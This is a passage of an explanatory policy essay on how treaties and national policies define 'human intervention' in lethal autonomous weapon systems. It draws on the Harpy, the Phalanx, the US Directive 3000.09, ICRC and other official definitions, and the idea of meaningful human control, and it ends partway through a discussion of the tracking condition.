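# What counts as human intervention in lethal autonomous weapon systems

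## How a weapon comes to strike a target, and where people take part

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Since 2014, governments have been discussing whether to restrict or ban such weapons, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference gave its expert group two more years to work on an instrument. The conference left open whether that instrument will be legally binding, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

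Any instrument on autonomous weapons, whatever its legal form, has to define which weapons it covers. Drafters usually do this with the phrase "without human intervention" or a close variant. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) collects several versions. The US Department of Defense refers to weapons that act "without further intervention by an operator", and a UN negotiating text of June 2026 uses "without intervention by a human operating the system".

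Neither version can mean that people played no part. Even a fully autonomous system is "never entirely human-free", as Schmitt and Thurnher argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013), because someone has to program it and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. A treaty or policy for weapons that act without human intervention therefore has to specify which human acts count as intervention. Many acts could count, and they occur throughout the course of an attack.

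### The steps of an attack

Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that the study of human control over weapons should begin with how armed forces choose and attack targets. Sari describes this process using NATO doctrine, which organises an attack as a "joint targeting cycle".

The cycle begins with the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approving the sets of targets that may enter the process, and the commander of the operation issuing guidance on what the attacks should achieve. Intelligence staff then locate things of interest, describe them, work out what each one does for the enemy, and put those that meet a set standard on a candidate list. Next comes a quality check on whether the intelligence is accurate and recent and its sources are credible. This is followed by a validation review of whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and whether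 attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. Some candidates are put on a restricted list or a no-strike list at this point.

Planners match the remaining targets with weapons, estimate the harm to civilians and rank the targets by priority. The joint force commander approves the final list and passes it down to the commands that will carry out the strikes. Before firing, the crew must still obtain "positive identification", which means reaching reasonable certainty, by eye or with electronic sensors, that the thing in front of it is the validated target. Somebody then activates and fires the weapon, and staff assess the result.

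The word "human" covers all of these people, though their jobs differ a good deal. A commander sets aims and gives approval. A planner proposes targets and pairs them with weapons. A programmer wrote the weapon's software, perhaps years earlier and with no particular war in mind. An operator, such as a pilot, a launch crew member or a sailor at a console, is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" in the US definition that Sari quotes.

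NATO calls this long route deliberate targeting, and it suits targets that planners know about in advance. Targets that appear too late for this, such as a missile launcher that has just driven out of hiding, go through a shorter route called dynamic targeting. Its steps are to find the target, fix its position, track it, decide on the attack, engage, exploit the result and assess it. People apply the same criteria as in deliberate targeting, but faster and less formally. A commander with the necessary authority approves the attack on the specific target that the sensors have detected, though in direct combat those doing the fighting make the whole choice.

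The two routes overlap in practice. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, Ekelhof gives the example of an F-16 carrying satellite-guided bombs to a military compound. Planners picked the compound in advance, but the situation around it can change before the aircraft arrives, so the dynamic steps take place within the deliberate ones.

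On Sari's account, targets are selected in stages, as successive groups of people apply their criteria to narrow a pool of candidates. Machines could in principle do each of these tasks, and they already do some of them. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data and suggests targets to intelligence analysts. Habsora is a decision-support system, so it applies no force itself, and at least one human decision comes between its output and an attack.

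An autonomous weapon takes over the end of the sequence. Sari thinks a weapon that runs the whole sequence is unrealistic for now, partly because a munition cannot carry the computing power and network connections of a headquarters, and partly because judging the reliability of an intelligence source is hard to automate. These are limits of technology in 2026 and may not last. But with the weapons that exist, people still seem to do most of the early work.

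Modern weapons also automate many tasks that almost nobody worries about, such as navigation, flight control and self-diagnosis. The Red Cross introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014 for the tasks whose automation raises legal and ethical concerns. In current UN discussions, these are identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Engaging a target means using force against it. States still disagree about where identifying ends and selecting begins.

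### One launch of the Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, probably the most cited example of a weapon that performs all three critical functions. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, which flies a search pattern over an area until it finds an air defence radar to dive into. IAI's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and IAI advertises on its website that crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

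A manufacturer has reasons to play up its product's independence, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) came to the same view in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017). It found only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack targets in complete autonomy after launch. All four were Israeli, and the Harpy was the oldest.

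Suppose a commander wants to open a safe corridor for aircraft through enemy air defences. Before the launch, people settle nearly everything except the individual target. Someone decides to attack enemy radars and judges the Harpy a suitable weapon. Someone draws the area in which it may attack and enters coordinates or a route. Someone has already compiled a library of the radar signals that hostile systems emit. With a later version, the Harpy NG, people can also load rules that rank targets, so that the weapon turns to secondary targets if it cannot find the preferred ones. The crew then launches the weapon from a canister on land or on a ship.

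The signal library is a set of target profiles, which are stored descriptions that a weapon compares with its sensor data. A profile may describe a tank by its shape and height, and usually describes a submarine by its sound. The Harpy's profiles describe radar emissions. When the Harpy reaches its area, it switches on its seeker, picks up radar signals and compares them with the library. If a signal matches, the weapon dives into the source; otherwise it ignores the signal. Sari observes that the match serves as both validation of the target and approval to strike, two steps that people perform in an ordinary attack.

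After the launch, nobody looks at the particular radar the weapon has found, checks what is next to it, weighs the likely harm to people nearby or approves the dive, and nobody can call the dive off. The software does not assess the risk to people nearby either. SIPRI found that the target-recognition software in service in 2017 worked by simple matching and could not detect whether civilians were around a target. Planners can reduce the danger by choosing the area and hour carefully, but they have to rely on a forecast of who will be there.

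The forecast may have to stay accurate for hours. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours.

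Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition doesn't need a more sophisticated sensor or software than a homing missile. But the person launching a homing missile has to know more about the target. The HARM, a homing missile, flies for four and a half minutes, which is too short to search for a radar, so a crew that fires one without a specific radar in mind has probably wasted it. The crew of a Harpy, a loitering munition, can launch it without knowing that any radar is there.

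Activation, or setting the weapon working, therefore plays a different role in the two cases. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) explains that a person chooses the target or a specific group of targets before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. For the Harpy, activation is the last human act that affects the strike.

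### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate sorts weapons by three labels, popularized in large part by Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both "without any human input or interaction".

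The words themselves are older. Human Rights Watch wrote that robotic weapons "are often divided" in this way, and quoted a forecast from the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Schmitt and Thurnher cite a 2003 study for the US Joint Forces Command with "Taking the Human Out of the Loop" in its title.

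The labels correspond only roughly to the terms in US policy. In a later briefing paper, Human Rights Watch (2013) matched "on the loop" with the US term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and "out of the loop" with "autonomous weapon system", but noted that "autonomous weapon system" also covers supervised weapons.

A larger difficulty is that an attack involves many tasks, and describing a person as in, on or out of the loop does not specify which task is meant. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a landmine and a toaster, which both run without a human in the loop once somebody has set them. The comparison is useless without stating what each machine does. They conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task, so they apply the three labels only to "selecting and engaging specific targets". By that definition, a homing missile has a human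 in the loop even if nobody can recall it, because a person chose its target. If the labels were applied to the missile's final steering instead, the human would be out of the loop.

Such disagreements are common in the literature. Human Rights Watch describes Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, as sending a recommendation to an operator, who must decide at once whether to give the command to fire. By that description, a person is in the loop. Schmitt and Thurnher list Iron Dome among human-supervised systems, which have a person on the loop, and note that it can also operate automatically. Each description may be accurate for a different mode.

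Outsiders often cannot tell which mode a crew uses. SIPRI counted 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, people decide whether to engage, and another 49 can engage without an operator's direct involvement. For 31 more, SIPRI could not tell from public sources whether an operator is involved.

Whether the Harpy acts without human intervention depends on how the wording is read. It attacks only after someone has ordered a launch, and a launch order is, on a loose reading, a "human command". On a strict reading, no weapon at all works "without any human input", since somebody must have loaded the target profiles. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher, who opposed a ban, said that none had got past the design stage. Israel had developed the Harpy and sold it abroad long before then, and in 2015 Scharre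 and Horowitz classed it as a weapon with the human out of the loop. No change in the weapon explains the disagreement, which seems to come from different ideas of what counts as autonomous.

Human Rights Watch also treated a weapon under very weak supervision as effectively "out of the loop", so the label depends on whether there is a supervisor and on how well that supervisor can do the job.

States have run into the same problem at the UN. The Netherlands has favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Estonian and Finnish delegates have referred instead to a person's final interaction with a weapon before it delivers force. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider the Dutch approach too permissive. Military writers also use "loop" in a different sense, for the "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which each side tries to complete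 faster than its enemy.

### Four questions in one word

"Intervention" has the same defect as "loop", so it helps to divide the term into separate questions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) divides the human role under the law of armed conflict into personal, material, temporal and geographical dimensions, or "who must do what, when, where and how". Four slightly different questions matter for defining a weapon: who acts, when, on what, and with what power to change the result.

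Some definitions mention only one person, which raises the question of whose actions count as intervention. A definition that refers to intervention "by an operator" excludes the analyst who built the signal library and the commander who approved the mission, however much they shaped the attack. They may be included if the definition says only "human".

The time between the last human decision and the strike varies just as widely. A crew was to place CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979, on the ocean floor and activate it. The mine would then listen for submarines and release a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. The crew's last decision might come long before the strike, while a pilot who fires a homing missile decides shortly before impact. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the earlier the decision, the more it depends on assumptions about what the place will look like when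 the weapon strikes.

People may also choose a single radar, a group of vehicles in one place, or a kind of target anywhere inside a boundary. The CBU-105, an American bomb in Work's survey, releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. A person picks the group, and each munition finds its own vehicle within it. LOCAAS, which the United States tested but never fielded, could have searched 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. A person makes a choice with both weapons, but the US Department of Defense treats weapons like the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous, while Work classes LOCAAS as autonomous.

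Even a person who is watching the right target at the right moment may lack the power to affect what happens. According to SIPRI, some loitering munitions have a mode in which the operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. The crews who supervise missile defences such as the American Aegis and Patriot systems may have less power over any one shot. Scharre and Horowitz note that these crews may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, although they can shut the system down before it makes another. The operators of a Harpy have no power over it after launch, but they have a great deal beforehand because they set the search area. Moving that area a few kilometres east could lead the Harpy to destroy one radar instead of another, even if the operators didn't know that either was there.

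## The view that autonomy depends on what the machine does after activation

The simplest way to define an autonomous weapon is only by what it can do after someone activates it, regardless of earlier human decisions. On this view, the Harpy is autonomous because after launch it can find a radar and dive into it without human help, however much planning went into the launch. The United States has defined autonomous weapons this way since 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was using a similar definition by 2016.

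### The US definition

The US definition comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the Department of Defense. The directive does not bind the rest of the government, and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

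The word "further" implies that activating the system was already an intervention, and it excludes that intervention and everything before it from consideration.

The word "can" matters as much, because a weapon that is able to strike without a person's help counts as autonomous even if a person may still interfere. The directive therefore includes operator-supervised weapons, which give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. It can fire without a sailor's help, though a sailor may be able to stop it. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States named the Phalanx and the Aegis missile defence system as the kind of weapon it wrote the definition to describe.

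The directive also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. On its own, such a weapon may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class such as a model of tank.

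The two definitions overlap because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on how the armed forces intend to use it. A weapon fits both if it can pick its own targets but the armed forces intend to use it only against targets an operator has picked. For most practical purposes, the directive classifies weapons by their intended use.

The definition mainly serves to decide which weapons need special approval. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this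 review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. Calling the Phalanx autonomous therefore adds very little burden for the US Navy.

### From "human operator" to "operator"

The 2012 version had the same structure but referred to intervention "by a human operator". The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a working paper for the UN expert group, reproduces the 2012 definitions. Comparing them with the 2023 text shows that the drafters removed the word "human" throughout. "Human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised". The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon used to require that "human control is retained" over the choice of targets, and now requires "operator control".

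Commentators disagree about whether this changed anything. Human Rights Watch wrote that the new text preserves the 2012 definition, and Paul Scharre also held that its core had not changed. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author in 2015, was by then the Pentagon official responsible for the revision. He had told Breaking Defense (2023) the previous year that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

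*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* takes the opposite view. The directive defines an operator as a "person", and a corporation can be a person under American law. The article concludes that a human might one day switch on a company's decision-making software, which would then activate the weapon.

This reading seems strained, since "a person who operates a weapon" ordinarily means a human being, and the directive still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If it were right, though, a program that counted as an operator could select targets as well as activate the weapon. A weapon that struck only those targets would then be semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. The old wording explicitly ruled this out, and restoring one word would rule it out again.

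The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update is meant to keep pace with AI and respect the chain of command, but the memorandum gives no instruction about the definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 definition is probably still current, though an unpublished revision is possible.

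According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, in April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets, and the new text envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The doctrine is separate from the directive and describes how the armed forces may fight in future.

### The Red Cross definition

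The ICRC's 2016 definition covers any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". In this definition, selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

The detail in the ICRC's list addresses a complaint that the political scientist Heather Roff made in 2014 about the US wording. She objected that "select" might or might not include detecting the target, and that if a person does the detecting, some of the ethical problem goes away. The 2023 directive doesn't settle this, because it defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". But the ICRC's list is unclear about whether a weapon has to perform all the listed tasks or just some of them, which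 matters for a missile that tracks a ship after a person has identified it, since that missile performs at least one.

The ICRC's definition also leaves out "once activated", "further" and "operator", so readers have to decide for themselves from what point intervention counts, and whose. The two definitions still cover much the same weapons, and both deliberately include weapons that already exist. The ICRC included them so that governments could examine what makes some existing weapons acceptable and use the answer to judge new ones.

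### The case for defining weapons by function

A definition of this kind is useful because people can test it without deciding whether the machine understands, judges or chooses as a person does. Suppose engineers place a radar on a range without telling the launch crew where it is. The crew launches a Harpy and then does nothing more. If the Harpy dives into the radar, it has selected and engaged a target without further intervention.

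The British definition of 2018 lacked such a test. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) wrote in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that AI was very unlikely ever to acquire this capability. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents to support its commanders. Informed people could disagree indefinitely about whether such an agent understands a commander's intent, but it is usually much easier to establish whether a weapon hit a target that nobody had picked.

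The test is easiest for the weapon's owner. Foreign governments and researchers can rarely fly the weapon themselves, which is one reason SIPRI could not always establish the operator's role. If the weapon attacks without waiting for a command, the test shows that it can select targets, but if it waits, the result is less conclusive because its autonomous mode may be switched off.

Of the arguments for this view, the United States stresses durability most. In its 2017 paper, it warned against definitions that rest on "specific technological assumptions", because advances in engineering would soon make them obsolete. It rejected definitions by level of autonomy or type of machine reasoning for the same reason, and noted that several incompatible taxonomies already existed. It also compared a weapon's software to a rocket engine. The law of war governs how people use a rocket, whether its engine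 burns solid or liquid fuel, and the United States thinks the law should likewise apply regardless of which algorithm a weapon runs.

Levels of autonomy have the same problem that Scharre and Horowitz found with the "loop" labels. Different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of autonomy, as the UN expert group noted in 2018. The US definition avoids this problem by covering only target selection and engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) notes that both this definition and the UN draft of November 2024 are based on the operator's role in those two tasks, not on the weapon's sophistication.

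The record so far supports the claim that the test is durable. The same test covers the Phalanx and the Harpy, which are decades old, and the V2U, a Russian loitering munition of 2025. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U can use AI to find and attack targets with no link to an operator.

The weak point in this definition is the phrase "weapon system". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the June 2026 memorandum, argues that the software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike them should itself count as a weapon system. A central program might pick a building and send its coordinates to a drone, which flies there and explodes. The program selects the target, but only the drone carries a warhead. Together they select and engage a target without further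 intervention, so whether they meet the definition depends on whether they count as one system. Just Security raises a similar concern about networks of connected weapons. The definition can keep "select and engage", but it will need a rule for where one system ends and another begins.

The United States also has an interest in this definition because it opposes a ban. The definition includes the Aegis and the Phalanx, which the United States says navies have used "for decades without controversy", and this makes a ban on the whole category look unreasonable. That doesn't make the definition a bad one. But the United States was in no hurry for the UN to adopt any definition, and in 2017 it told the expert group that a working definition was unnecessary. By 2024 it had conceded that the lack of agreement about which weapons were under discussion was dividing governments, and it presented its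 own definition again. In 2025 it gave the group a further paper on this one question, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

### Twelve official definitions

Most governments that have defined autonomous weapons have not followed the American approach. Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions from 2012 to 2020, ten from states (Canada, China, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States) and one each from the ICRC and NATO. They found four recurring themes: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose of the weapon. The definitions combine these themes very differently.

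China's 2018 paper lists five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, acts without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of circumstances, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2016, France required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and said that no such weapon existed. Germany referred to weapons that completely exclude people from decisions about their use. Israel offered no criteria and objected to any suggestion that weapons "decide".

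The table shows how these positions differ by applying six of the definitions to two existing weapons: the original Harpy, which operators cannot call back after launch, and a Phalanx whose crew can stop it. The classifications are inferences from the definitions' wording, not official positions.

| Definition | What it requires | Harpy | Supervised Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2012, 2023) | Can select and engage after activation | Yes | Yes |
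| ICRC (2016) | Can select and attack without human intervention | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands (2017) | Engages targets that match set criteria, and nobody can stop the attack | Yes | No |
| China (2018) | Five characteristics, including learning | No | No |
| France (2016) | No supervision of any kind; a future weapon | No | No |
| United Kingdom (2018) | Understands higher-level intent | No | No |

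Taddeo and Blanchard criticise the narrow definitions for diverting attention from weapons that armies can already buy. They also note that such a definition allowed Britain to declare that it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 replied that the statement could sound progressive without constraining anything, since Britain's definition covered nothing that anyone was building.

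In their view, the French definition makes a different mistake by confusing autonomy with the absence of control. They argue that automation makes human intervention unnecessary but still leaves human control possible. They credit the US directive with getting this right by including supervised weapons in its definition.

Their own definition starts from computer science. An autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. People deploy it to exert physical force, and it can "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent's intervention. It may also be able to change its own "transition rules", and may operate with or without human control.

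An agent's internal state is its configuration at a given moment, and its transition rules determine how it moves from one state to the next. A Harpy changes state when it stops searching and starts to dive. If it could rewrite its matching rule after a miss, it would be changing a transition rule, which is a form of learning.

Taddeo and Blanchard fault the US and ICRC definitions for ignoring this ability to adapt. A weapon that learns is harder to predict, and one that keeps learning in the field is no longer exactly the weapon that lawyers and engineers approved. This is a serious concern, but it doesn't show that learning belongs in the definition. The US directive addresses it outside the definition, by requiring a new senior review when a modified weapon's algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones. Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition makes learning optional, so the clause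 about it doesn't change which weapons the definition covers.

Two other features of their wording do affect what the definition covers. The "or" in "identify, select or attack" seems to admit a weapon that performs only one of the three tasks by itself, which would include many guided missiles. Most definitions refer to a human, but theirs refers to "another agent", so a drone that receives its targets from another computer might not count as autonomous unless the two are treated as a single agent. Their definition is more precise than the American one about what happens inside the machine, but less clear about which weapons it covers.

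### Homing missiles

Homing missiles are an awkward case for any definition based on function. Some lock on after launch. The missile flies to an area, switches on its seeker, finds something there and hits it, and the crew does nothing after firing. Yet the Department of Defense classes these missiles as semi-autonomous when their crews use tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets an operator has selected.

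Two crews could fire identical missiles, and only one launch might count as semi-autonomous. One crew has tracked an enemy warship and times the launch so that the seeker switches on above it. The other fires down a shipping lane in the hope that a warship will be there. In both cases the seeker switches on and detects a ship, and the missile strikes it. The second launch falls outside the semi-autonomous category because no operator selected that ship. The missiles behave the same way after activation, so the launches differ only in what the crews knew and intended beforehand.

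The exclusion of homing missiles depends on who picked the target, which nobody can determine by examining the missile. It also depends on how likely the seeker is to find the right ship, and the directive doesn't specify how likely that must be. American officials don't always apply the exclusion. The 2024 submission lists "lock-on-after-launch" weapons alongside the Aegis and the Patriot as long-established weapons that can select and engage targets.

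A defender of the functional view could reply that "selecting" always means settling something that people have left open. The first crew left nothing open, so its missile had nothing to select. This is probably the best way to understand the word. But it makes the machine's function depend on earlier human decisions, which the definition was supposed to set aside.

### Landmines

A pressure mine can explode months after a soldier arms it, when someone steps on it. No operator intervenes after activation, and nobody picks the victim. Mines that a soldier detonates by command are different because a person triggers the explosion. Few people want to call a pressure mine an autonomous weapon, and several proposals would exclude it from the category.

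One proposal is that a mine makes no choice among alternatives. Canada's defence department defines autonomous systems partly by their ability to "select among various courses of action", and the British definition has a similar phrase. A pressure mine can only explode or not explode. But the original Harpy does not have many more options. When it detects a signal, it either dives or keeps searching, and if there is only one radar in the area, it has no other target to choose. Some mines also discriminate between targets. An anti-tank mine that needs the weight of a vehicle to set it off will ignore a person on foot, and CAPTOR listened for hostile submarines. Weapons differ by degree in how many alternatives they have, and this proposal gives no reason to draw the line just above the mine.

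Another approach is to leave mines out because they have their own law. The US directive excludes them by name, without giving a reason. It also excludes unguided munitions, which nobody would call autonomous, so the exclusion doesn't show that mines would otherwise meet the definition. The United States offered a rationale for this kind of boundary in its 2017 paper, which says that lawyers write a definition to fix the scope of a particular rule. The paper's example is a protocol to the CCW that defines "remotely-delivered mine" in order to restrict such mines. Excluding mines is a sensible way to keep two sets of rules from conflicting, but it doesn't show that mines lack autonomy. It also fits some mines better than others, because the protocol concerns mines on land, while CAPTOR lay on the ocean floor and behaved much like an underwater Harpy.

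Taddeo and Blanchard offer the most developed proposal, which separates automatic from autonomous machines. An automatic machine only reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal, and its behaviour stays the same unless a trigger or a person changes it. They classify landmines as automatic. An autonomous machine can change its internal state without another agent's direct intervention. In their view, even a simple rule-based system is autonomous if it can do this.

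The ICRC wrote in 2019 that there was no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems, and the British Ministry of Defence called the assessment of autonomy subjective in 2018. Taddeo and Blanchard answer that the theory of artificial agents has drawn the distinction well enough. They seem to be right about a plain pressure mine. But a mine with a timer that disarms it after 30 days also changes its internal state without anyone's intervention. To exclude that mine from autonomous weapons, they have to argue that it has no goal while the Harpy has one. Observers can test whether a weapon changes state, but it is much less clear how they would test whether it has a goal. The functional view was attractive because it avoided such questions.

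The distinction also has little to do with why people worry about these weapons. Nobody looks at the particular target before a mine or a Harpy strikes, or checks who else is nearby. Anyone who objects to the Harpy on those grounds has at least as much reason to object to the mine, which cannot tell a soldier from a child.

It may be better to accept that a mine is a very crude autonomous weapon and exclude it explicitly. A treaty could define autonomous weapons by function and add that it does not apply to mines already subject to other rules. The treaty would then still cover CAPTOR and similar weapons unless other rules did, whereas the US directive excludes every mine regardless of how it finds its target.

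## The view that what matters is the quality of the human role

Many lawyers, philosophers and campaigners would rather start with the people who use a weapon than with a functional definition, which describes only the weapon. They ask what a person must know, decide and be able to do before an attack is really under human control.

### Why start with the person

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, places its duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose the weapon and method, and in some circumstances cancel the attack. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) argues in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that a machine cannot take over these duties, however capable it becomes. A weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured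 vehicle is running a process, not applying the rule against attacking civilians, and a commander has to anticipate the results of that process when deciding whether the attack is lawful.

The group also concludes that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, because the law requires a judgement about each attack. If armed forces could stretch the word "attack" to include a month of strikes across a province, one decision at the start would cover them all, and the commander who made it might know very little about any particular strike.

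This argument shows that somebody has to judge, but it doesn't settle how specific the judgement must be. The treaty sets no maximum size for an attack, and Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects. A defender of the Harpy could reply that its commander made the required judgement before launch.

Responsibility is another reason to start with the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of legal liability require only that a person caused the harm, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A soldier who deliberately destroyed an ambulance would be a war criminal, but if an autonomous weapon destroyed one and nobody involved understood that it might, a court may have nobody to convict. Philosophers call this a responsibility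 gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the right kind of control as one that avoids such gaps.

Nobody can detect this kind of gap by examining what the weapon does. Under the US directive, a weapon that strikes only the targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if the operator has no idea what those targets are. A Phalanx counts as autonomous even if its crew understands the gun thoroughly and has checked that no friendly aircraft are near the ship. Both classifications are correct under the functional test, although the Phalanx crew exercised more judgement than the operator of the semi-autonomous weapon.

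### Article 36's two premises

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 in Article 36's *Killer Robots*. A British defence minister, Lord Astor, had just promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less definite. It described an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. According to the doctrine, letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise but thought it meant little until the government explained what it would accept as control.

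In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the campaign group Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini point to an earlier use in an article on robotic warfare from about 2001, but Article 36 made the term a diplomatic slogan.

Article 36 bases the idea of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Together, these premises imply that weapons need substantial human control. The word "meaningful" expresses this requirement but does not specify how much control is enough.

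Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, partly because it excludes so little. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) illustrates it with a weapon that could "roam at will" and kill people without reporting back to an operator. The group doubted that any state would defend such a weapon. Even the Harpy differs from it, because the Harpy's crew chooses where it searches. The second premise is much more demanding, because it implies that a weapon can have a person in the loop and still be outside human control.

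The group's account of what would be enough has grown over time. In April 2013 it had three requirements. First, the operator and planners need information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. Second, an operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

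The 2016 paper adds that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users, and it extends accountability to those who build the weapon and supply the information. It also calls for "a potential for timely intervention", but says only that some ability to stop a weapon "may be necessary" if it operates for a long time. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) adopts the group's description of what people should control: when, where and how they use weapons, against what or whom, and with what effects.

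In places of equal complexity, a larger search area or a longer search always means less control, because the commander knows less about what the weapon will encounter. Article 36 gives the example of the SMArt 155, a German artillery munition that searches a patch of ground and strikes the first object with the right heat signature. A tractor or a school bus might match too. If the patch is small and the search is short, the commander can still be expected to know which vehicles are there.

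### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to turn the slogan into something engineers could design for. They started from the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone acting because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

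They call the first condition tracking. The weapon, together with the people and equipment around it, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks whether children are present at a target if two statements are true of it:

- If children were present, the system would register them.
- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

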